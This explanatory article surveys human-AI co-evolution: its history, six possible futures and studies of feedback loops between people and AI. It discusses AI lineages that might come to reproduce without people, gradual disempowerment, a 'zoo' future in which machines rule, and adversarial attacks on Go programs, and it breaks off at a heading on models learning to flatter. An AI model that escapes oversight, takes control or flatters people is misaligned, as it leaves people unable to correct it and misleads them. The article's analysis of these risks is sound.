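# Cooperative co-evolution of human and machine intelligence

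## What does it mean for human and machine intelligence to co-evolve?

Co-evolution is a process in which two populations or systems keep changing in response to each other. Biologists use the idea to explain pairs such as flowers and pollinators, or predators and prey. Others have applied it to people and machines, one as early as 1863. People build machines, the machines change how people work and think, and people then build different machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the comparison closer, because machines now do some of the thinking, including some of the design of their successors. Whether human and machine intelligence can keep developing together in a way that benefits both is an open question. Computer scientists, economists and evolutionary biologists have all worked on this question, but they do not always mean the same thing by "co-evolution".

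### A loose sense and a strict sense

In the loose sense, co-evolution is a process in which people and AI algorithms "continuously influence each other", as Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) put it in *Human-AI coevolution*. Their main example is the recommender, the software that suggests the next video, product or driving route. Companies train this software on users' choices, and its suggestions then affect what users choose next. Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that librarians and television advertisements also steered people's choices, but they say recommenders differ in their reach, persuasiveness and speed, in the number of interactions, and in the permanent record kept of each suggestion and response.

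Unlike that definition, the strict biological sense of co-evolution involves reproduction and inheritance. Each population exerts natural selection on the other, so the traits of one affect which members of the other leave more descendants. This requires things that multiply, heritable differences among them, and some competition in which those differences matter. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems increasingly meet these conditions. They apply the idea to AI lineages, families of systems that share weights or a training recipe and pass their behaviour on to successors. Lineages multiply when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common, even if no AI system wants to reproduce.

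The game of Go shows how far humans and machines can adapt to each other without biological selection. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that learned partly by playing against itself, played the champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game stunned professionals, and analysts later judged it a real innovation. Lee lost the match but won the fourth game with an equally unexpected move 78. Some years later, researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained a program to find weaknesses in Go systems that outplay humans, and taught amateurs to win with its method. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) presents these events as a chain of adaptation and counteradaptation. It classes the changes in tactics as cognitive adaptation, as distinct from genetic adaptation, which takes generations. The players and programs were different at each step, so a community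 of players and developers adapted rather than any one pair.

A human generation lasts some 25 years, while an AI model may have a successor within months, so AI has had almost no time to affect which human genes spread. Habits spread faster than genes, and most of the change on the human side is cultural. Farmer and Belin (1990) pointed out in *Artificial Life* that culture is Lamarckian, because people pass on what they have learned in their own lifetimes, which biological inheritance does not allow. The strict sense of co-evolution therefore fits AI lineages better than it fits people, at least for now. Lo and Zhao's model assumes that AI behaviour can raise or lower the growth of the human population, but no one has measured this effect.

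### How one AI system gives rise to the next

The AI system behind a modern chatbot is at its core a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random. Developers then have the system predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of text, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve later predictions. Further training shapes the system's behavior. People rate its answers, or a program checks whether its code runs or its calculations are correct, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely.

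To deploy a system, a company copies the finished weights onto many computers and lets customers use the system. Each running copy is an instance. Instances of one model have the same weights, so they share its strengths and faults. Many instances can run at once. For example, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents simultaneously on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.

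Meanwhile the developers are working on a replacement. Sometimes they continue training from the old weights. Sometimes they start with fresh weights but reuse much of the data, training code and methods of scoring answers. They can also use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. All three methods can pass on the old model's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody noticed or wanted. Customers move to the new model, and eventually the company switches the old one off.

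The closest biological comparison may be breeding dogs or wheat, since people do most of the selecting. But breeders select for traits they can see. Similarly, companies keep the AI models that score well on their tests, and customers keep using the ones that please them. Neither is quite the same as selecting for what is good for people.

### Four abilities that can move apart

It is unclear what it would mean for "human intelligence" to rise as people and AI co-evolve, because at least four abilities are involved and each changes over time in its own way. The first is unaided ability, which is what a person can do without AI. The second is what the same person can do with AI. The third is what institutions such as firms, courts and research fields can do, which depends on how people divide work and check one another as well as on how clever they are. The fourth is what AI systems can do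 on their own.

Suppose a bookkeeper finds 70 of every 100 errors in a set of accounts, and 85 with an AI assistant. Three years later the assistant is better, the bookkeeper has stopped checking by hand, and together they find 95. Working alone, the bookkeeper now finds 50. In this invented example, ability with AI rises while unaided ability falls, and a manager who counts only the errors caught would see steady improvement. Losing a skill by relying on a machine to exercise it is usually called deskilling.

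If the assistant alone also finds 95 errors, the bookkeeper no longer adds anything to the result, though the pair still looks like a successful team. The firm catches more errors than before on an ordinary day, but fewer when the assistant is out of service. If every firm in the country uses the same assistant, they may all miss the same five errors.

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart drew three of these distinctions in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He separated processes that happen entirely within a person, processes that artifacts carry out without human intervention, and composite processes that need both. A person can compose a short memo in their head, but a complicated one takes pencil and paper, which already makes the process composite. Engelbart was willing to speak of amplifying intelligence, but added that this did not imply trying to raise anyone's native intelligence.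 The gain belonged to the whole system of a trained person together with tools, language and methods, so someone who loses the tools may lose the gain.

### What makes the relationship cooperative

Co-evolution does not always benefit both populations. Leafcutter ants bring leaves to the fungus they eat, which helps the fungus grow, and the fungus has become easier for the ants to eat, as Frisch and colleagues describe. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both populations a mutualism. Parasitoid wasps, by contrast, lay their eggs in caterpillars, and the caterpillars die. The caterpillars' immune systems evolved to resist the eggs, and the wasps in turn evolved a venom that shuts down this resistance. The wasps and caterpillars have shaped each other about as much as the ants and fungus have.

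For the relationship between people and AI to be cooperative, both sides have to gain from it. Those gains have to sustain the relationship, so that either side loses if it stops contributing. People also have to keep the power to change the arrangement. This last requirement has no counterpart among ants, and it is a judgement about what people should want rather than a biological finding.

An AI lineage "gains" when it gets more computing power, copies and successors. This definition doesn't assume that any AI system has feelings or interests. For people, "gains" has its ordinary meaning, which covers more than output. For example, the bookkeeper's firm gained, but it is less clear that the bookkeeper did.

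Mutual gain can fail to sustain itself. Suppose one AI lineage spends part of its resources making people healthier and richer, an example of aligned behaviour (behaviour that serves people). Richer people can buy more computing power, and they may spend it on every lineage, including those that did nothing for them. The rivals then grow faster than the helpful lineage because they share the benefits without giving up resources to help people. Lo and Zhao conclude that part of the human response has to reward the helpful lineage in particular.

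Software can depend on people without benefiting them. The computer viruses of the 1980s depended on people completely. Farmer and Belin observed that the viruses were too fragile to evolve by themselves and changed mostly when human programmers rewrote them. Yet they did their hosts no good, and in 1988 one of them brought computing to a standstill at many American universities and national laboratories. This relationship was parasitic, meaning that one side gained at the other's expense. An AI product that holds its users' attention while leaving them worse off would be a modern case.

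Replacement is different again, though it can look like partnership from outside. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described large military and industrial control systems whose human operators mainly performed the functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate. People and machines worked side by side, but Licklider would not call these systems symbiotic, because the people were there more to help than to be helped.

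People can change the arrangement today because they control AI reproduction. Companies, customers and governments decide which systems to fund, copy, restrict or retire. That control could weaken if AI systems learn to maintain and copy themselves, or if institutions come to need people less. Writers on AI risk call the second possibility gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence without a sudden takeover, during which people might remain comfortable.

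### From Butler to Vinge

Worry about the evolution of machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He suggested that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped plants and animals, so that clocks, for example, might go extinct once everyone carried a watch.

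Butler expected machines eventually to surpass people, who would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. Butler reasoned that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. Lo and Zhao built their model to test this conjecture. But Butler also wrote that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own, and that people have every interest in helping them do so. Later in the letter, Butler calls for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, but the kindness and the alarm are less contradictory than they look, because people could benefit from the machines' care, as a well-kept horse does from its owner's, and still have no say in the terms.

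Licklider's paper appeared almost a century later, in March 1960. It compared the partnership between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the wasp, which depend on each other because the tree needs the wasp to pollinate it and the wasp needs the tree for food. In 1957 Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He thought computers could take over that work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

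Licklider regarded human-machine symbiosis as an interim stage, because he thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions in due course. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". His analogy of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it is an odd fit for a temporary partnership, since neither species can outgrow its need for the other.

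Engelbart, writing in October 1962, set no such limit. He expected gains to continue for as long as the relevant sciences advanced, because so many parts of the human system could be improved. His report also explains, better than Licklider's, why the two sides change together. For example, a machine that lets a writer copy and rearrange text quickly makes new ways of drafting practical. These make more complex thinking manageable, which creates a use for further tools. Engelbart proposed to begin with tools for computer programmers and to put their increased ability into the next round of research, with people involved in every round.

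In a 1990 report, which became a book chapter the following year, Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would emerge within fifty to a hundred years. At first people would redesign the machines' "genome", much as engineers revise the blueprints of a car, and both people and machines would benefit. Farmer and Belin called this stage "symbiotic Lamarckian evolution". Later the machines might take over their own redesign, change very quickly, and perhaps compete with people. Licklider had already imagined machines that could think without human help, and Farmer and Belin added the ability to reproduce without it, which is the condition Butler had named. They did not think it would clearly be bad if machines succeeded people. Artificial life might turn out hostile or wiser than its makers, and they thought it shallow to reject it merely because it was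 not human. Anyone who shares that view will put less weight on people keeping control.

Three years later the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the best-known forecast of the group. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted intelligence beyond the human level within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw AI as only one route to it, and thought "Intelligence Amplification" was probably easier because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in people. He used the term for almost anything that joined people to computers, from office networks and human-computer chess teams to brain implants. Human intelligence amplification now often means, more narrowly, raising people's own cognitive ability by biological or neural means. This would raise the score the bookkeeper gets without the assistant.

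Vinge had hoped that this route would also be safer, but was left unsure. Amplifying a few individuals could create what one of his reviewers called "a rather sinister elite". Humans also carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced version of a human mind shaped by "fang and talon". Vinge would say only that people should consider the proposals, because they might provide more options.

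## Which futures have people described for the two together?

Writers since Vinge have described where machine intelligence and amplified human intelligence might lead. Some classify these futures by how far AI advances. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, for example, gives five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But AI's progress alone does not determine how people will fare, since they could manage very capable machines or be kept by them as pets.

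People have described at least six futures for human and machine intelligence together. Some offer these as forecasts, others as proposals or warnings.

### AI stays a tool inside human institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the least dramatic future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They distinguish inventing a method from making useful products with it, and both from changing how organisations operate, which is slower. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors for decades, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

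Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over more tasks, more human work will consist of controlling it. People would specify what a system should do, limit what it can reach, check its results and stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. Even a highly capable program can't move money without access to a bank account, and people can grant such access sparingly. Firms also have commercial reasons to keep control, since a system that often does the wrong thing is a poor product. Regulation and liability give them further reasons.

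This future requires organisations to adopt AI slowly enough for people to understand and check it, though AI itself can keep improving. Adoption could go faster than that if AI agents learn an office's routines by themselves, since the office would then need much less rebuilding than the factories did. A firm that drops human checks might also undercut one that keeps them. Checking is also a skill that fades without practice, so the bookkeeper who has stopped checking by hand would be a poor overseer of the assistant.

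### AI slows down while people become more capable

Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, announced their resignation on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reproduced part of the post, in which McCoy said they suspected that humanity was on track for permanent disempowerment. McCoy had begun to feel that the job was no longer helping to prevent this, and planned to pursue "Coevolution" full-time.

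*Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026) quotes a longer statement from the same day, in which McCoy says that the AI field is not prepared for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, and that voluntary slowdowns are not enough. McCoy proposes that developers pace the most advanced models while people use neurotechnology, with help from existing AI systems, to make themselves smarter. People would then use their improved minds to decide what to do about recursive self-improvement. McCoy grants that the human mind may not scale infinitely, but thinks it absurd to suppose that it has already reached its limit.

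McCoy also writes that people and AI "must grow together", which would require people to improve as fast as AI for as long as AI kept improving. This is more demanding than preparing people to decide well about self-improving AI. For that, they would only have to improve enough to make one very good decision, provided that AI's self-improvement was delayed until they were ready to make it.

The arrangement would stay cooperative because people could still understand what AI was doing and refuse it. Huffman, a software engineer, doubts that anyone could create and enforce guardrails strong enough to keep the plan from leading to the outcomes McCoy fears. Huffman would quite like a maths coprocessor connected to the brain, but not an internet connection, and suspects that McCoy's vision is closer to the latter. An internet connection, unlike a coprocessor, could bring in things its owner never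 asked for.

McCoy's statement doesn't explain how to make competing companies and countries slow down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario subtitled *Plan A*, covers this at length. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group offers Plan A as a recommendation for what should happen instead, not as a prediction, though it does mean to predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan.

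*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way. Each country publicly declares its computing hardware, and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably with checks that computers are only running finished models. Development later resumes slowly. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Governments deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which is like nuclear deterrence but with computing hardware as the target. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

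Plan A and McCoy's proposal would both gain time but use it differently. The AI Futures Project wants the time for making AI safe and spreading power over it widely. The group gives little attention to raising human intelligence, even in its sketch of a much longer pause. When a reader asked why, an AI Futures Project author replied that enhancement was just one of several ways to be better prepared, along with better public reasoning and widely available lie detectors. Enhancement could also backfire, since enhanced people might race to build superintelligence and get there sooner, or early brain implants might make many of their users slightly insane.

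The reader thought this greatly underrated enhancement. The reader argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (about 45 points) lower, people would probably never have noticed that superintelligence was dangerous, so an equal increase might reveal options that no one can see today. The reader said humanity would use a longer pause to make people smarter. The author had been imagining a small group of exceptional children, and thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's IQ that far within 30 years.

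If the author is right about the timing, McCoy's proposal needs a much longer slowdown than Plan A provides, something closer to Plan S, the group's name for a complete and permanent pause. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps in worse geopolitical conditions, and that the longer it lasted, the more likely it would be that someone built superintelligence in secret. Still, one of the plan's authors conceded in the online discussion that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

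### People join themselves to machines

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that co-evolution was already under way through phones and social media. Altman expected superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He thought two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he saw was for people to serve as a "bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. McCoy used the same image in 2026, urging people to take themselves seriously as more than a bootloader.

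Altman's idea of a merge was broad enough to include either electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. D. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, was more specific at the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver, predicting that people will choose to have computer chips put in their brains, according to a press article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). Phoenix expects that a colleague will get one first and that others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". The article is sceptical that the technology is close.

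Phoenix calls this merger "the next major transition". Biologists use "major evolutionary transition" for an event in which separate entities become one unit that reproduces and is selected as a whole. A brain chip would not obviously qualify, since the children of people with chips would still be born without them.

The appeal of merging the human brain with a machine is that neither part can benefit at the other's expense. But this depends on the brain continuing to contribute something. If the machine part improves every year while the brain stays much the same, the machine part could eventually do just as well alone.

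In Phoenix's account of how chips would spread, people get one because they can't compete without it. They would then find it hard to give up, even if the manufacturer raised the price or changed what the chip does. For the relationship to remain cooperative, people would need a realistic way to disconnect and enough unaided ability to manage afterwards.

### People and AI remain separate and trade

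People and AI could also cooperate without merging. *A Case for Coevolution*, a paper posted in March 2026, proposes an "informational and cognitive commonwealth" in which people and AI systems take part voluntarily as free, rational agents. They exchange information openly and fairly because this makes all of them better at adapting and better off in the long run. The paper argues that a group discovers more when its members search in different ways and face few barriers to sharing what they find, so people and AI have reason to value each other if they search differently.

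However, open sharing can reduce that difference. When everyone sees the best result so far, many will copy it and stop looking elsewhere. If all the researchers in a field consult the same AI system, they might share information perfectly and still explore less than before. The commonwealth therefore needs people to keep thinking in ways that AI doesn't.

The paper acknowledges that such arrangements have been hard to sustain because incentives gradually erode transparency and trust. Someone who conceals a discovery, or passes on a false one, can gain at the expense of those who share honestly. The paper proposes that AI agents verify information and monitor exchanges, which may catch cheating that people would miss. This would also give the agents a good deal of power, since people who can't check their monitoring have to trust their reports.

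The economic principle of comparative advantage gives some support to the idea that unequal partners can trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI instance can write 10 reports or run 100 analyses, while a person can write 1 report or run 2 analyses. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up 10 analyses for each report it writes, while the person gives up only 2. If the person writes a report and trades it to the AI for 5 analyses, both gain.

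Comparative advantage guarantees people a gain from trading with AI, but the gain may be too small to live on. Suppose that for $1 anyone can run an AI instance for an hour and get ten reports. No one will then pay a person more than 10 cents for a report, so a person who writes one an hour earns at most 10 cents an hour. Selling information may be even harder, because an AI system that has learned what someone knows doesn't have to buy it again. People would have to keep supplying things that AI could not get more cheaply elsewhere, such as fresh observations or information about their own changing wishes.

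### People are well kept but no longer govern

McCoy expects that, on the current path, people will end up "ruled over by machines (of loving grace)". The phrase comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan about machines watching over people and animals. AI researchers often use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI brings catastrophe. McCoy suggests thinking instead about "p(zoo)", which Huffman explains as the probability that people effectively become animals in a zoo that AI maintains.

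McCoy thinks a zoo could result if people keep scaling up AI with today's alignment techniques and then let AI improve itself. For the result to be a zoo rather than a disaster, those techniques would have to work fairly well, and the machines would have to end up caring for people without valuing their self-rule. People might also hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better, until people could no longer take any back.

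*The Intellectualist* compares this to an 1840 passage in *Democracy in America* by the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville. Tocqueville imagined an authority that would provide for people's security and spare them the burdens of life. He feared it would keep them in perpetual childhood, a position much like that of the well-kept horse Butler described some twenty years later.

People in the zoo would have no means of correcting a mistake in what the machines valued, however small it was at first, whereas citizens today can sometimes vote out a bad government, strike or leave. Even so, most people today have little influence over how their country is run, and many might accept even less in return for health, safety and plenty.

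The kindness might not last, either. Each generation of AI would have to pass it on to the next, even though AI would not need people. If AI lineages competed, those that devoted fewer resources to people could grow faster, as in Lo and Zhao's example of the helpful lineage and its rivals. Such a relationship could benefit people for a long time, but it would not be cooperative, because AI would lose nothing by ending it.

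The AI Futures Project warns that if companies race to build superintelligence and succeed in aligning it, a tiny group of people, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Everyone else might then be well looked after but have no say, while the systems obeyed whoever was in charge.

### People lose influence step by step

Gradual disempowerment would not need superintelligence. A position paper by the computer scientist Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference and summarised by *The Intellectualist*, describes how it could happen. Ordinary people have much of their bargaining power because businesses need workers and customers, and governments need people to take part in public institutions. As machines take over these functions, even voting and consumer choice could become less effective. Automated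 information systems could also shape what people want, and so how they use the influence they still have.

Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. An office that automates its paperwork, for example, may well serve the public better. So a society early in this process might look just like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, with AI systems doing useful jobs inside human institutions. The relationship stays cooperative as long as those institutions still need people, or as long as people use their remaining power to secure rights that don't depend on being needed. Cooperation ends when people can no longer reverse what they have delegated, and they may not notice when that happens.

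### How the six compare

The six futures are easier to tell apart by what happens to human ability and whether AI still depends on people than by wealth, since any of them could make people richer.

| Future | Does human ability rise? | Does AI still depend on people? |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays a tool inside human institutions | Ability with AI rises; unaided ability may fall | Yes, people deploy it, direct it and check it |
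| AI slows down while people become more capable | Yes, including unaided ability, if enhancement works | Yes during the slowdown; later it depends on what people decide |
| People join themselves to machines | Yes while connected; perhaps not after disconnecting | Only while the brain adds something |
| People and AI remain separate and trade | Probably, through shared knowledge | Partly, for whatever it cannot get more cheaply elsewhere |
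| People are well kept but no longer govern | It need not, and could fall | No |
| People lose influence step by step | Ability with AI may rise, while unaided ability probably falls | Less and less |

These futures also depend on different rates of progress. The one Narayanan and Kapoor describe is compatible with rapid progress in the laboratory, as long as institutions adopt the technology slowly. McCoy's proposal requires slowing AI development until human enhancement has had time to work. A merge requires the link between brain and machine to improve quickly enough for the brain to remain useful. Trade can continue despite a wide gap in ability, as long as people still have something to sell.

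McCoy's zoo requires that AI far surpass people and that efforts to make it care about them keep pace. Gradual disempowerment has the weakest requirements, because AI could improve quite slowly and still replace people faster than they changed their laws and institutions to protect their influence.

Some of the futures can turn into others. A society in which AI is a well-run tool can drift into gradual disempowerment if human checks become a formality, though early on it could turn back by restoring them. Gradual disempowerment could end in a zoo if the machines are kind, or in something worse otherwise. The trading commonwealth would become a zoo if people ran out of things to offer and AI systems kept providing for them. McCoy's proposal could become a merge, because neurotechnology that makes people smarter may do so by connecting them to AI. The zoo seems much harder to escape, since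 people could leave only if the machines let them.

Even a successful slowdown could lead to gradual disempowerment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s under the plan. According to a footnote in the scenario, shown in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project announcement, the average person's real wealth would rise about 200-fold during that decade, partly because of a "Citizen's Dividend". People would be far richer, but few employers would need them, so they would lose the power to withhold their work. Their influence would depend on governments keeping to the agreement and on people being able to hold governments to it by other means.

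## How do people and AI systems already change each other?

All six futures would develop from a process already under way, and recommender systems are its simplest example. When a listener plays a song that a music service suggested, the company records the play and later retrains its software on millions of such records. The retraining changes later suggestions for every listener. Pedreschi and colleagues regard this feedback loop as the core of human-AI co-evolution.

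### What the loop does in recommenders

The loop can make the software's predictions less accurate. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which software sends officers each day to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers find more crime there because they are looking there, and their reports go back into the software, which sends them to the same districts again. Eventually, the simulated pattern of crime no longer resembled the historical one. The researchers who built the simulation could correct this by making the software less likely to send officers back to a district as reports from it came in.

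It can also turn good advice for one person into bad advice for a crowd. In 2017 three navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Similarly, shopping recommenders can lead each customer to try more products while steering all customers towards the same ones. Better predictions do not necessarily preserve variety. In one mathematical model a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed its users' interests, while some randomness in their choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing.

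Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that trace the full feedback loop. The available data usually record what people chose but not what the recommender had just shown them, and outsiders don't know how often a company retrains its software. A researcher who sees listeners' tastes narrowing therefore can't tell how much of the change the recommender caused. Experiments on real platforms can measure how the software affects people. Twitter, for example, compared users who had a personalised timeline with users who saw posts in reverse chronological order, and found that personalisation amplified political messages, those of mainstream right-wing parties more than those of the left. But the experiment didn't measure how people's changed behaviour then affected the software. To study both effects, researchers would need the suggestions, responses and retraining records from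 every round, and the platforms own nearly all of this data.

### A small bias goes round once

Psychologists can build a feedback loop between people and AI in which they know the right answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad.

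Another 50 people did the task alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They picked up the bias themselves and were not just copying, because the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time, and 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks.

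The same procedure with people in place of the network had no clear effect. The human advisers, who had learned from the first group's answers, said "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time. The people who saw their answers went from 50.6 to 51.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason is that the human advisers were less biased than the network. Another is that participants took more notice of AI, changing their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network but 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as another person's, the bias still grew, but only to 55.3 per cent in the last block. So people can also pick up a bias from an adviser they believe to be human, if the adviser is biased enough.

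The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When trained on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When trained on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces give no clue to the label, always guessing the more common label is the best strategy. People's answers were correct only 63 per cent of the time, which left the network a lot of noise to handle by guessing "more sad".

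Accurate AI had the opposite effect. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased algorithm pushed their estimates in its direction. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, though the two had influenced them equally. Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32 per cent of the time before seeing these pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

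The experiment completed only one cycle of the feedback loop, because nobody trained a second network on the second group's answers. It also did not test whether the bias lasted after people stopped working with the AI.

### What happens if it keeps going round

A toy calculation gives some idea of what repeated rounds could do. Suppose that the model's bias is *a* times the human bias, and that people then move a fraction *w* of the way towards the model. If the human bias starts at *h*, after one round it is

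(1 − *w*)*h* + *w* × *ah* = (1 − *w* + *wa*)*h*.

If *a* = 1.2 and *w* = 0.3, a human bias of 10 points gives a model bias of 12, and people move three-tenths of the way towards it, to 10.6. Each round multiplies the bias by 1.06, so after ten rounds it is 17.9 points. If *a* is 0.8 instead, the factor is 0.94, and ten rounds reduce the bias to 5.4 points.

Whether the bias grows depends only on whether *a* is above 1, while *w* sets the speed. Teaching people to distrust AI lowers *w*, which slows the damage from a model that exaggerates their errors but equally slows the benefit from one that reduces them.

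In reality *a* is not a fixed number. For Glickman and Sharot's network it was about 1 with nearly correct labels, about 5 with people's own answers and about 17 with random labels. People also correct themselves. Without any AI, the first group's bias fell from 6.7 points in its first block to 1.9 in the later ones. In the toy example, the bias would stop growing if people lost 6 per cent of their starting bias each round through their own experience. Runaway bias is therefore more likely in judgements that people seldom check, such as who looks like a good manager, than in a forecast of tomorrow's weather.

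### People pick up the language of chatbots

Language shows the influence of AI on a much larger scale. A word that chatbots overuse may appear in an essay only because the writer pasted it in, but people can't do that in unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes of spontaneous talk for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), a study they later extended to April 2026. They looked for words that ChatGPT tends to add when it edits human text. For each one, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

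Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above its expected level, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 per cent. Sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. By the end of the period studied, "delve" had fallen below its expected level. People had come to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, remained more common.

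Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment lasted only one session, and the effect was about as large as the one people have on each other in conversation. But millions of people talk to a single model, so its habits reach far more people than one person's do.

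Chatbots also adapt to their users. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compared the two sides of real conversations and found that the models moved towards their users' style about twice as far as the users moved towards the models'. A model's adaptation normally ends with the conversation, because its weights do not change during it, but the person may go on using words picked up from the model.

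AI can change what people say as well as the words they use. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

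Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem in a further test. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT was released, and had three AI models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions in various directions. The models made larger changes that all moved the essays in much the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. For example, one student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. The grammar edit removed "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

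When many people get help from similar models, each person may benefit while the group's work becomes less varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reviews several such findings. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. Sourati and colleagues found that AI made writing more uniform across 880,000 texts while leaving the core content the same. This second result seems to conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding about meaning, but the two studies may be measuring different things, since a text can keep its topic and main points while its conclusion changes.

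Some of these texts affect institutions. AI wrote or heavily edited 21 per cent of the peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance than human reviews did, and gave scores a point higher on average. Researchers may learn to write for AI reviewers.

### Human ratings can teach a model to flatter

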